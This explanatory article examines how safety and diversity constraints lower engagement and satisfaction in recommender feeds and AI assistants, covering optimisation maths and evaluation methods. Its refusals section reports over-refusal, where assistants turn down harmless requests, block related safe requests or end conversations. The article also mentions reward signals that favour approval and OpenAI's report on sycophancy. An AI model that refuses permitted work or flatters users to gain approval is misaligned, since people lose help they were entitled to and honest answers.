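# The cost to user satisfaction of safety and diversity constraints on AI systems

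## Objectives, constraints and the price of a constraint

A recommender is a computer system that chooses and orders items, such as posts, films or songs, for each of its users. An assistant is a language model that answers people's requests in conversation or carries out tasks for them. Developers tune both to maximize some quantity, such as clicks, time spent, predicted ratings or users' approval, which is called the system's objective. They also impose separate requirements on the output, called constraints. For example, a feed must not show ten near-identical pictures in a row, and an assistant must not explain how to make a nerve agent. The output has to meet a constraint even if that lowers the objective. Every company with a feed or a chatbot has to find out how much its constraints lower the objective and whether they leave users less satisfied.

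Pinterest, a service for browsing and saving pictures, has tested the effect of removing a diversity constraint from its home feed. *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026), by the engineers Jiacong He, Dafang He and colleagues, reports that when the company switched off the stage of the feed's software that keeps similar pictures apart, users saved more pictures on the first day. By the second week the gain had become a loss, and sessions were shorter. In a test on the version of the stage that Pinterest introduced in 2021, time spent fell by over 2% after the first week. The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and saving a picture doesn't prove that a user is satisfied. Even so, the reversal is a good reason to check what was measured, and when, in any claim about what a constraint costs.

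### What the systems maximise

Most recommenders predict a score for each pairing of a user with an item, then sort the items by score. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe matrix factorisation, which came to dominate the field during Netflix's prize contest of 2006 to 2010. The system gives every user and every film a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, which it infers from past behaviour. To score a film for a user, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose each list has only two entries, one for romance and one for comedy. For a user with (0.9, 0.2), a romantic drama with (0.8, −0.1) scores 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, and a horror comedy with (−0.7, 0.5) scores −0.53. Neural networks now produce the numbers, but recommenders still show the items with the highest scores, in descending order.

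The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, rests on predictions of fifteen separate actions. In the documentation that X (2026) published with the feed's code, a neural network estimates the probability that the user will like a post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, mute its author, report it, and so on. The score is a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

X's objective gives positive weights to likes and reposts and negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. X later released the weights as well, as Slashdot reported, and it changes them often. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of the December 2026 code, puts a like at 0.708 and a "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 in August. At those weights, a post that one reader in ten would like and one in 500 would mark "not interested" scores below zero on these two terms combined (0.071 − 0.111). One "not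 interested" cancels about 79 likes. X chose that ratio, and the objective contains many such choices.

X's network scores each post without regard to the other candidates. This keeps the scores consistent, but it also means that an author's first four posts don't affect the score of the fifth. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), however, weighed the balance of their feeds as a whole rather than judging posts one at a time. Any rule about variety therefore has to be applied after the scoring.

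An assistant has no stock of items to sort, so the objective enters during training. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It assigns each answer a number r such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

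so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. The assistant then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers likelier.

Developers usually combine several rewards. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the considerations behind ChatGPT's reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta published their weights in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). They trained three versions of an assistant, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, both as judged by expert annotators. A third reward, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the version, predicted whether an ordinary user would put a heart on the answer. Users of Meta's assistant do that to about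 one message in a thousand.

### Engagement, accuracy and satisfaction

Engagement is user activity that a platform can count, such as clicks, replies and time spent. In recommendation, accuracy is how often the recommended items are ones the user would choose or rate highly. Researchers often measure it by hiding some of a user's past choices and checking whether the system predicts them. Satisfaction is how good users judge the experience to be, either at the time or on reflection. Only satisfaction has to be measured by asking users, which partly explains why the other two are so common in the literature. De Pasquale and colleagues date the shift away from measuring satisfaction to the Netflix contest. Researchers had commonly paired accuracy figures with user studies of trust, usefulness and overall satisfaction, but during the contest much of their effort went into predicting ratings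 in a test set.

Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, give an example in which engagement and predictive accuracy don't reflect the user's welfare. Someone follows a recommendation to a highly rated restaurant across town, sits in traffic, and wishes they had gone to a nearby café instead. The visit raises engagement, and the system was accurate if it predicted that the person would go, but the person had a worse evening than they would have arranged for themselves.

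Something similar happens on feeds, because people reply to posts that annoy them. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports on a study of 715 X users by Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's stated values than posts that matched them. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up feeds around values they chose, the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. Stated values also differ from satisfaction, since people may approve of a feed that reflects their values and still find it dull.

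A constraint can lower one measure of performance and raise another. Replacing the fifth crime drama on a recommendation list with a comedy probably lowers accuracy, because the viewer was more likely to choose the crime drama, but the viewer may like the list as a whole better. Some researchers argue that accuracy is the wrong target.

### How developers impose a constraint

The crudest way to enforce diversity is a quota, such as at most three posts on one topic or two by one author. The software goes down the ranking and skips any item whose category is already full. If the value of a list is the sum of its items' scores, and no item belongs to two categories, this procedure finds the best list that the quota allows. Its weakness is that it ignores differences within a category. A quota on sport treats a chess report and a football report as the same, and does not distinguish two accounts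 of one match from accounts of two different matches.

Re-ranking by similarity gets round this. The classic version is maximal marginal relevance, which *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) traces to work by Carbonell and Goldstein in 1998. The software fills the list one slot at a time. For every item i still available, it computes

MMR(i) = λ · Rel(i) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(i, j), with the maximum over all items j already chosen

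and takes the item with the highest value. Rel is the relevance score, Sim is a similarity between 0 and 1, and λ, also between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At λ = 1 the result is the plain ranking. As λ falls, resemblance to the nearest item already on the list counts for more. Sim can measure whatever the developers care about: in *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021) it measures how alike two articles are in the way they frame an issue. Such slot-by-slot methods are popular, according to *Enhancing Recommendation Diversity by Re-ranking with Large Language Models* (2024), because they are easy to add to a recommender that already exists.

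Instagram applies a diversity penalty to notifications by multiplication. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) gives the final score as R × D, where R is relevance and D is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as a notification comes to resemble recent ones in author or type of product. At D = 0.5, a notification with a relevance of 0.8 scores 0.4 and ranks below an unpenalized one with a relevance of 0.5. Meta reported, in a passage quoted in Briefly's *Instagram Updates Notification Ranking to Reduce Repetitive Alerts*, that it now sends far fewer notifications a day and that users click on a larger share of them. The larger share is weak evidence that the penalty didn't reduce user satisfaction, because the share would also have risen if Meta had merely dropped the notifications least likely to draw a click, and total clicks could have fallen.

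Pinterest's first version scored whole sets of pictures using a determinantal point process. Under this method, two pictures with quality a and b and similarity s have a joint score of ab − s², which falls towards zero as the pictures get closer to being duplicates. In early 2025 the company moved to a method that needs less computation. It slides a window down the feed and lowers the scores of pictures from themes that are already overrepresented.

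Calibration takes the user's own history as the standard of variety. Steck, who coined the term in 2018, used an example that the survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) repeats: someone who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films should get a list with about 70% romance and 30% action. Without such a rule, the major interest tends to crowd out the minor one, as *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (2022) explains. To measure the mismatch between the history p and the list q, Steck used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems* (2025) also sets out:

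KL(p, q) = Σ p(g) · ln(p(g) / q(g)), summed over genres g

with a 1% admixture of p in q so that a missing genre does not send the sum to infinity. For the viewer in the example, a list with 80% romance has a divergence of about 0.03, and a list with nothing but romance has one of 1.13. The measure is lenient about proportions and severe about an interest that vanishes. The software subtracts a multiple of this number from the list's total relevance and looks for the list with the best result.

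Safety constraints on a feed mostly remove or demote items. Before scoring posts, X removes duplicates, posts from accounts the user has blocked, and posts containing words the user has muted. After picking the top posts, it removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Demotion keeps an item eligible but lowers its score. Since mid-2025, Pinterest has applied what it calls soft spacing to pictures of doubtful quality. Such a picture loses points for each other doubtful picture shortly above it, in inverse proportion to the distance between them. If one is directly above and another is three places up, the penalty is (1 + 1/3) times a coefficient that the company sets. He et al. write that Pinterest used to rely on outright filtering, which could make the feed worse when there was nothing to fill the gap.

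Refusing a request immediately lowers an assistant's measured approval, since people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Han and colleagues found that the model they had trained to predict hearts sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. The alternative to refusal is fallback, in which the developer passes a flagged request to a less capable model. The difference matters most for false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard flags as harmful. Suppose a safeguard flags 2% of harmless requests, and the weaker model's answers are worth 80% as much as the stronger one's. Refusing then loses 2% of the value of harmless use, while fallback loses 0.4%.

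### From the constrained problem to a price

All these devices are ways of handling one problem:

maximise U(x) subject to g(x) ≥ c

Here x is the output, which can be a list, an answer or a policy for producing them; U is the objective; g measures safety or diversity; and c is the minimum value g must reach. Uğurel and Yabe's rule for recommending outings fits this form. The system picks the place with the highest engagement score among those likely enough to leave the user better off than staying at home. If no place qualifies, it recommends nothing.

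The cost of a constraint is the best value of a stated metric without the constraint, minus the best value with it. A constraint only removes options, so its cost measured in U is never negative. Pinterest's second-week result is consistent with this because the earlier stages of its software mostly maximise immediate actions such as saves, while the loss appeared in what users did a week or two later.

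Suppose a feed has five slots. The available sports items score 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4 and 9.2, and the other items score 9.0, 8.8 and 8.6. The developers want variety, so they cap the number of sports items.

| Most sports items allowed | Best list | Total | Cost | Cost of the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (no cap) | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4, 9.2 | 48.0 | 0 | – |
| 4 | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.4, 9.0 | 47.8 | 0.2 (0.4%) | 0.2 |
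| 3 | 10, 9.8, 9.6, 9.0, 8.8 | 47.2 | 0.8 (1.7%) | 0.6 |
| 2 | 10, 9.8, 9.0, 8.8, 8.6 | 46.2 | 1.8 (3.8%) | 1.0 |

The four lists form a Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no goal can improve without another getting worse. Many other lists lie inside it. For example, a list with scores of 10, 9.8, 9.4, 9.0 and 8.6 has two items from outside sport and totals 46.8, although another list with the same variety totals 47.2. A company that blamed the cap for the whole drop from 48.0 to 46.8 would overstate the cap's effect by half, because careless selection caused 0.4 of the 1.2.

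The last column holds the shadow price: how much of the objective is lost when the constraint tightens by one small unit. It starts low and climbs, which is the basis for arguing that a modest constraint barely reduces the objective. Han and colleagues' figures show a similar pattern, with helpfulness falling faster as hearts increase. Their middle version drew 9.7% more hearts than the baseline with a 4% drop in helpfulness, and the version with the heaviest weight drew 28% more with a 16% drop. Each extra point of hearts therefore came with a loss of 0.4 points of helpfulness between the baseline and the middle version, and nearly 0.7 between the middle and heaviest versions. The comparison is rough, since the hearts come from a live test and the helpfulness scores from a reward model, and nobody knows whether better training would have beaten all three versions.

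A shadow price also links the two main ways of pursuing a second goal. Google Cloud's instructions for an optimisation tool, *Multi-objective optimization*, describe both: adding the goals together with weights, or maximising one while keeping the other above a threshold. In the five-slot feed, the two methods can produce the same list. If each sports item after the first loses between 0.6 and 1.0 points, the best list is the same as under a cap of three sports items. Maximal marginal relevance also picks those five items at λ = 0.93, if relevance runs from 0 to 1 and only sports items count as similar to each other.

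A cap and a penalty give different results when the alternatives are poor. Suppose the best items outside sport score 5 and 4. A cap of three sports items now gives 10 + 9.8 + 9.6 + 5 + 4 = 38.4, which is 20% lower than the score with no cap. The penalty changes nothing, because taking a point or less off a 9.2 still leaves it above a 5, so the user gets five sports items. Developers who use a cap know how varied the list will be, but not how much the cap will lower the score. A penalty limits the loss from any one swap, but the variety then depends on which items are available. De Pasquale and colleagues favour the penalty for fairness goals on feeds, and would let the system balance those goals over weeks, because enforcing them at every step may greatly reduce short-term engagement. A penalty doesn't suit a ban on nerve-agent recipes, because even one exception would be unacceptable.

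A tight cap can also leave too few eligible items to fill the feed. In the original feed, capping sports at one item leaves four items for five slots, and the total drops from 46.2 to 36.4. This is the same kind of gap as Pinterest's, except that no item is available to fill it.

The arithmetic does not determine what c should be. The company often decides, but outsiders can force the choice. According to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026), Meta had maintained for years that making its apps meaningfully safer would break them, then agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when nearly all US state attorneys general confronted it.

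The totals in the table are also correct only if the fifth sports item is worth its full 9.2 to someone who has just scrolled past four others. If it is worth only 8.5 by then, the list with no cap totals 47.3, which is less than the 47.8 for the list with a cap of four.

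## How the cost of a constraint is measured

Whether a cap on sports items in a feed lowers user satisfaction depends on how much a fifth sports item is worth to someone who has already scrolled past four. To measure this, a developer has to compare the feed with and without the cap, but a user sees only one version at a time. The cheapest methods use old records to estimate how users would respond to the version they didn't see, and the most realistic ones change what users see. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes how companies tend to use these methods in sequence. They rule out most candidates with estimates from old data, then run live tests on the few that remain.

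### Estimates from old records

Most published accuracy figures come from offline scoring, in which researchers test how well a recommender predicts choices hidden from it in a log of past behaviour. To measure a diversity rule's effect on accuracy, they score the recommender with and without the rule and take the difference. According to *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), offline scoring dominates research, and most academics have no access to a live platform.

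Offline scoring, which checks recommendations against a log of users' past choices, tends to overstate how much a diversity rule reduces user satisfaction, because users mostly choose from what the old recommender showed them. Suppose a streaming service has offered a viewer almost nothing but crime dramas. If a diversity rule replaces the fifth crime drama with a comedy, the comedy counts as a miss even if the viewer would have loved it, because the log has no record of the viewer watching it. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) treats the deployed recommender as a confounder because it shapes the feedback that researchers use to evaluate other recommenders.

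The distortion from offline scoring can be large. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) ranked recommenders by ordinary offline scoring, then ranked them again using much fuller records of what users liked. For the Chinese video app Kuaishou, the fuller record covered 1,411 people's responses to nearly all of 3,327 videos. The two rankings were roughly reversed under every scoring design, and the recommender that did best on the fuller record came no higher than 27th of 123 on the ordinary one. With film ratings from the MovieLens site, the rankings agreed weakly. When the target was the ten films at the top of the list, the best design put about 65% of pairs of recommenders in the right order, compared with 50% expected by chance. The Kuaishou result may partly reflect the decision to treat watching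 times as ratings, and the MovieLens check rests on 51 people. Still, measuring a constraint's cost also means comparing two recommenders, and these results give poor odds of ordering them correctly when they differ by only a percent or two.

Developers can get more out of a log by reweighting it. Suppose the old recommender chose items at random, with known probabilities. To estimate how an untried one would have done, they give each logged result more weight if the untried recommender would have been likelier to produce it. This is inverse propensity scoring. Aouali, Benhalloum and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems*, give the usual formula:

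V(new) = (1/n) · Σ rᵢ · π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the reward on occasion i (for example, 1 for a click), aᵢ is the item shown, xᵢ is the information about the user, and each π is the probability that a recommender shows that item to that user.

For example, a feed shows sport 90% of the time and culture 10%. In 1,000 impressions, the 900 sports items drew 90 clicks and the 100 culture items drew 8, for an overall click rate of 9.8%. The developers are considering a rule that would raise culture to 40% and reduce sport to 60%. They weight each click by its category's new share divided by its old share, which is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, for sport and 0.4/0.1, or 4, for culture. The weighted clicks come to 60 + 32 = 92, or 9.2% of impressions, so the rule would lower the click rate by an estimated 0.6 percentage points.

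That estimate is right on average if the old recommender had some chance of showing everything the new one would. But a third of it comes from eight clicks that each count four times. Two more clicks on culture would have reduced the cost to zero, and three would have turned it into a gain. Chance alone changes the estimate by about that much.

The more a constraint changes the feed, the larger the weights become and the more erratic the estimate. Aouali and colleagues give an extreme example with a million items, where the old recommender shows its favourite 99% of the time and otherwise picks at random. If it shows some item once in a million impressions and the user happens to click, the formula estimates that item's click rate at 10,000%. The problem is worse for diversity rules because they act on lists. The formula can only use records where the old list exactly matches the new one,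 and there are about nine billion ways to fill five slots from 100 items. *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) explains that reweighting records of people's preferences between language models' answers has the same problem when the new model differs much from the old.

YouTube reduces the problem by showing two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions for a small fraction of requests. To test a new ranking formula, engineers check which video of each pair the formula would put first, then average users' responses to those videos. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, compared these estimates with the results of 100 past A/B tests and found a correlation of 0.82 for one secondary metric. That is good enough for adjusting weights automatically, which YouTube uses the method to do. The method can't measure the value of a whole list, because it scores each video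 separately.

Simulation can put a price on lists that nobody has ever seen. Developers fit a model of how users choose, change the recommendations in the model, and recompute the choices. In a common form, each item j has an appeal u(j), which goes up by a bonus when the system recommends the item. The chance that the user picks it is

P(j) = e^u(j) / (1 + Σ e^u(k)), summed over all items k

where the 1 stands for doing something else. Take two films with appeals of 0 and −1, and a bonus of 1. If the service recommends the first film, the user watches one or the other 76% of the time. If a rule makes it recommend the second, the figure is 67%. The answer depends heavily on the formula. This one has no term for boredom, so a varied list can never beat a list of the most appealing items. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, checked their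 model of Netflix viewing against a randomised experiment, with a correlation of 0.86, and still declined to make precise claims about value to users.

### Live tests and the number of users they need

In an A/B test, the company randomly assigns users to a version with the constraint or one without it, then compares the two groups' average satisfaction. Because the groups differ only by chance, the measured difference is right on average over many tests. In any single test, though, one group will happen to contain more heavy users than the other. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (Ekstrand, Kluver and colleagues, 2026) defines an experiment's power as the probability that it detects an effect of a given size as statistically significant. The usual target is 80%.

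Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the number of users this takes. If a metric has standard deviation σ across users and each group has n users, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of SE = σ√(2/n). An estimate counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 SE from zero. For 80% of estimates to clear that line, the true effect δ has to lie another 0.84 SE beyond it. So δ = 2.8 SE, and solving for n gives

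n = 2 · 2.8² · σ² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ²

People vary widely in how much they use an app. If the standard deviation of usage equals the mean, detecting a 1% change takes 16/0.01², or 160,000, users per group, and detecting a 0.1% change takes 16 million. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect size, so, as *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) points out, detecting an effect half as large takes four times the sample.

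A study with 1,000 users per group is large by academic standards, but its standard error is about 4.5% of the mean. If a constraint lowers use by 5%, the study has only a 20% chance of detecting the loss. Even an estimate of exactly zero is compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 9% gain. *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) warns that underpowered tests can give false confidence that a change does no harm. A finding of "no significant loss" in a small study is therefore weak evidence of no loss, and readers should look for the interval around the estimate. Small losses also add up. Twenty constraints that each reduce use by 0.5% reduce it by nearly 10% together, but detecting the effect of each one would take 640,000 users per group.

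Small studies also exaggerate the losses they detect. With 1,000 users per group, only an estimated loss of about 8.8% or more is significant. If the true loss is 5%, any significant estimate is therefore at least 75% too high. Kohavi and colleagues discuss a published test in which a new web page supposedly raised the share of visitors who took the desired action by 337%, based on 12 of 75 visitors to the new page and 3 of 82 to the old one. Detecting even a 10% improvement, which would be large, required 41,642 visitors per group.

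A company can run a test with fewer users if it removes some of the noise. One widely used method, CUPED, adjusts each person's result for their activity before the test began. If earlier and later activity have a correlation of 0.7, this roughly halves the variance, and so halves the sample needed. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, Ushiku and Saito, 2026) describes another way to reduce the data needed. In a constructed test where the researchers knew which of two algorithms was better, comparing A/B averages picked the wrong one in 27% of trials, while reweighting a single log to estimate both algorithms' results did so in 9%. Each reweighted estimate was noisier, but both came from the same data, so much of the error cancelled when the researchers subtracted one from the other. The paper adapts this method to A/B tests,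 where it needs half as much data as existing methods for the same error rate.

### Errors that more users don't fix

Tests typically last three days to three months, according to 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities at a workshop described in *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The experts largely agreed that a short test correctly shows the direction of an effect. In an analysis of 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

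Changes to content quality, which include many safety constraints on feeds, can have different short-term and long-term effects. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook weakened its quality rules for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most metrics, with about 0.4% more impressions, but after two years they were less active. A test of two or three weeks would have suggested that both sets of rules reduced engagement. Workshop participants cautioned, however, that published cases overstate how common such reversals are, because reversals make better stories.

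People abandon a service gradually. On social media, according to Sigerson and colleagues, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap halves every month, a two-week test picks up 29% of the final effect. A count of activity can also rise when the service gets worse. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a search engine whose worse results led to more queries per user, because people had to search more to find what they wanted.

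Users also react to change itself. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes a novelty effect, in which people's initial interest in something new fades, and a primacy effect, in which their response grows as they get used to it. An early reading therefore understates the cost of a diversity rule if users click on a varied feed out of curiosity at first, and overstates it if they need time to get used to the feed. When Pinterest tested badges, the rise in daily users shrank from 7% to 2.5%. At least one platform discards the first few days of data, although the experts disagreed about how often novelty changes a decision.

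A short test can be misleading even when it measures retention, which looks like a safer metric. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a change can raise retention during a test but lower it in the long run. Suppose a service has equal numbers of casual users, 50% of whom stay from one month to the next, and loyal users, 98% of whom stay. A change raises retention to 55% among casual users and lowers it to 95% among loyal users. Over one month, overall retention rises from 74% to 75%. But the average loyal user now stays for 20 months instead of 50, while the average casual user stays for 2.2 months instead of 2.

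A small drop in the average can also mean a heavy loss for a few people. If a filter halves how much 1% of customers use an assistant, say nurses who ask about drug doses, and affects nobody else, average use falls by 0.5%. Detecting that drop again takes 640,000 users per group, but 64 per group would be enough in a test of nurses alone. The developers have to choose which type of customer to test in advance, though. If they search through twenty unaffected types afterwards, they should expect to find one significant difference by chance.

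When a company tests a rule on 5% of users, creators still get 95% of their audience through the old ranking, so they have little reason to change what they post. Once the rule covers everyone, they may produce more of what it favours, which reduces the loss in user satisfaction, or they may learn to disguise the same material so that it passes. A larger random sample of users doesn't solve this problem. To measure how creators respond, the company would have to apply the rule to a whole country or a whole community of creators.

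### Browser extensions and surveys

Researchers who can't run a platform's A/B tests can still reorder volunteers' feeds with a browser extension. The extension intercepts the posts that the platform sends, passes them to the researchers' server, and displays them in a new order. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used this method for six months on three platforms. The feeds are real and the company has no say in what the researchers publish, so the method is a useful check on what companies report about themselves.

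However, the browser extension only works on desktop, while most people use social media on their phones. Someone who dislikes the altered feed can switch to their phone, and the researchers will record only that they spent less time on the site. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and answered at least one survey. Those who stopped later did not differ significantly from the rest, but this doesn't show that the two groups were the same. Creators also have even less reason to adapt to a few thousand volunteers than to a company's own test.

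Researchers have to survey users to measure satisfaction itself. Surveys need fewer people than counts of activity do, because answers vary less. On a five-point scale with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, detecting a 1% change takes 10,000 answers per group, compared with 160,000 users in the example above. But answers are difficult to get, and Stray and colleagues received 16,823 responses to their first survey and 3,739 to their last.

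Users who have left don't fill in questionnaires, so a constraint that drives away unhappy users can raise the average satisfaction score. Suppose 80 users rate a service at 4 and 20 rate it at 2, for an average of 3.6. If ten of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to nearly 3.8, although nobody is happier. Comparing only people who answered both before and after doesn't solve this problem. The company has to follow up with those who left, or at least report departures alongside the scores.

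### Votes, refusals and benchmarks

Developers of AI assistants can show people two answers to the same request, one from a version with the constraint and one from a version without it, and ask them to vote for the better one without knowing which is which. If the constraint makes no difference to voters, the constrained version wins half the time. Detecting a drop to 49% takes about 20,000 votes. Voters give their first impression of a single answer, so answers that please at a glance do better, and a refusal will usually lose to an answer even where the developers want a refusal. The result also depends on what the voters ask. If none of them raises a sensitive subject, a safety constraint never takes effect and seems not to reduce satisfaction.

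Needless refusals are rare in ordinary use, so researchers test for them with harmless requests that are likely to be refused. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The share of such prompts that an assistant turns down is its over-refusal rate. Because the prompts are chosen to provoke refusals, this isn't the rate that users experience. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that the small model Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of safe prompts in the XSTest set. If one ordinary request in 200 resembles those prompts, users would see one needless refusal in about 4,700 requests. The rate also depends on which prompts are used, because a model that rarely refuses on one set may refuse often on another.

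Counting refusals treats them all alike, even though some probably leave users less satisfied than others. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale instead. At step two, the assistant may decline the exact request but offer a useful alternative, and at step five, it blocks even related requests that are safe or ends the conversation.

An over-refusal rate means little without a measure of safety, because an assistant that refuses nothing gets the best possible rate, zero. Safety is harder to score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* had two language models judge the same answers, and their results had a correlation of 0.99 for over-refusal but only 0.36 for borderline cases of harmful compliance. Researchers can therefore agree more closely on how often a constraint blocks harmless requests than on how much harm it prevents.

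A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers, can measure how safeguards affect harder work. The developer runs it once with the safeguards off and once with them on, and the gap between the scores is the cost. Suppose a model solves 80% of tasks without safeguards, and the safeguards flag 3% of the tasks, which are no harder than the others. If the assistant refuses the flagged tasks, the score drops to 77.6%. Sending them to a weaker model instead would make the drop smaller. A published score from the run without safeguards would overstate the performance customers get. The size of the gap depends on the mix of tasks. A set of computer security problems will trigger safeguards far more often than most people's work does, and a set of school mathematics problems may never trigger them.

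### One setting or the whole curve

All these methods can mislead when they compare safeguards that offer different levels of protection. Suppose one safeguard stops 90% of dangerous requests and blocks 2% of harmless ones, while a rival stops 80% and blocks 1%. Nobody can tell from these figures which is better, because most safeguards have a threshold that the developer can adjust. If the first safeguard's developer relaxed it until it stopped 80% of dangerous requests, it might block only 0.5% of harmless ones. The rival's lower rate of false positives would then be the result of a looser setting. A fair comparison varies the threshold on both and measures how many harmless requests each blocks at the same level of protection.

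The trade-off curve can also be traced for recommenders, though doing so on live users used to require running several models at once. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (Wilm and Normann, 2025) describes how the German online shop OTTO did it with a single model that takes the balance between predicting clicks and predicting purchases as an input. The shop randomly split customers into five groups and gave each group a different balance. From two weeks of data covering 26.5 million impressions, it estimated that a 1% improvement in predicting clicks went with 0.9% more clicks and a 0.2% fall in the share of clicks that led to a purchase. A developer could use the same method to estimate how much each increase in diversity lowers clicks or purchases.

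## The case that safety and diversity have an unavoidable price

OTTO's experiment measured one trade-off curve, between predicting clicks and predicting purchases. The argument that safety and diversity always reduce user satisfaction rests on the general shape of such curves. When developers tighten a constraint, the best attainable value of the objective stays the same or falls, and it usually falls faster as the constraint tightens.

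### Fewer options and a rising price

A constraint can't raise the best value a system can attain on an objective, because every output that meets the constraint was also available without it. Tightening the constraint can only remove more outputs, so it can't raise the best value either. The best value stays the same only if one of the best outputs already met the constraint. Retraining with a constraint can still improve a poorly tuned system, but the gain comes from the tuning, and equally good tuning without the constraint would have done at least as well on the same objective.

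Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, work out what a ban on unsafe answers does to an assistant. They assume that training maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from the starting model. The best the assistant can then do is to answer request x with answer y with probability

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x) if y is safe, and 0 if it is unsafe

Here π_ref is the starting model's probability of giving that answer, r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. The ban removes the unsafe answers and keeps the odds of the safe ones relative to each other the same. It therefore lowers the best attainable value on a request by −β · ln(1 − p), where p is the chance that the best unconstrained assistant would answer unsafely. The loss is about 0.01β at p = 1%, 0.69β at 50%, and 4.6β at 99%. It is never negative, and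 nearly all of it comes from requests that would probably have drawn an unsafe answer.

Each further change lowers user satisfaction more than the last because developers start with the changes that lower it least. In the five-slot feed, each swap removed a stronger sports item than the one before and added a weaker alternative, so the satisfaction lost per swap rose from 0.2 to 1.0.

More generally, if the frontier is concave, each equal tightening of the constraint lowers usefulness by at least as much as the one before. Concave means that a straight line between any two points on the frontier never passes above it. This holds whenever developers can mix two versions of a system and care only about averages. Suppose an assistant scores 100 for usefulness when it stops 90% of dangerous requests, and 90 when it stops all of them. Sending half the requests to each version gives a usefulness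 of 95 while stopping 95%, so the best version that stops 95% must score at least 95. Going from 90% to 95% therefore lowers usefulness by at most five points, and going from 95% to 100% lowers it by at least five.

This second argument is weaker than the first, because a company can't mix versions when a ban, such as the one on nerve-agent recipes, allows no exceptions. Some safeguards also require a large fixed amount of resources. For example, a program that screens every request may need nearly as much computing power to look for one kind of danger as for ten, so adding the first kind takes the most. Neither argument shows how much user satisfaction is lost, and the loss could be tiny.

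### Rivals with fewer constraints

Competition can turn a small loss of satisfaction into a large loss of users. Suppose two assistants are equally good and people choose between them by the formula that reward models use, in which a one-point lead in satisfaction would attract 73% of users. If one company adds a constraint that lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points, its share falls from 50% to 47.5%. If users were ten times as sensitive to differences in satisfaction, perhaps because they could compare the assistants side by side and switch for free, its share would fall to 27%. A social media feed has the same problem if hiding toxic posts reduces the time people spend on it and a rival leaves those posts up.

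The company also bears the loss, while much of the benefit goes to people who aren't its customers. Refusing to provide a nerve-agent recipe, for example, does nothing for the user who wants it but protects the people who might have been poisoned, most of whom have probably never used the assistant. A company that considers only its own users will therefore choose less safety than the public would want.

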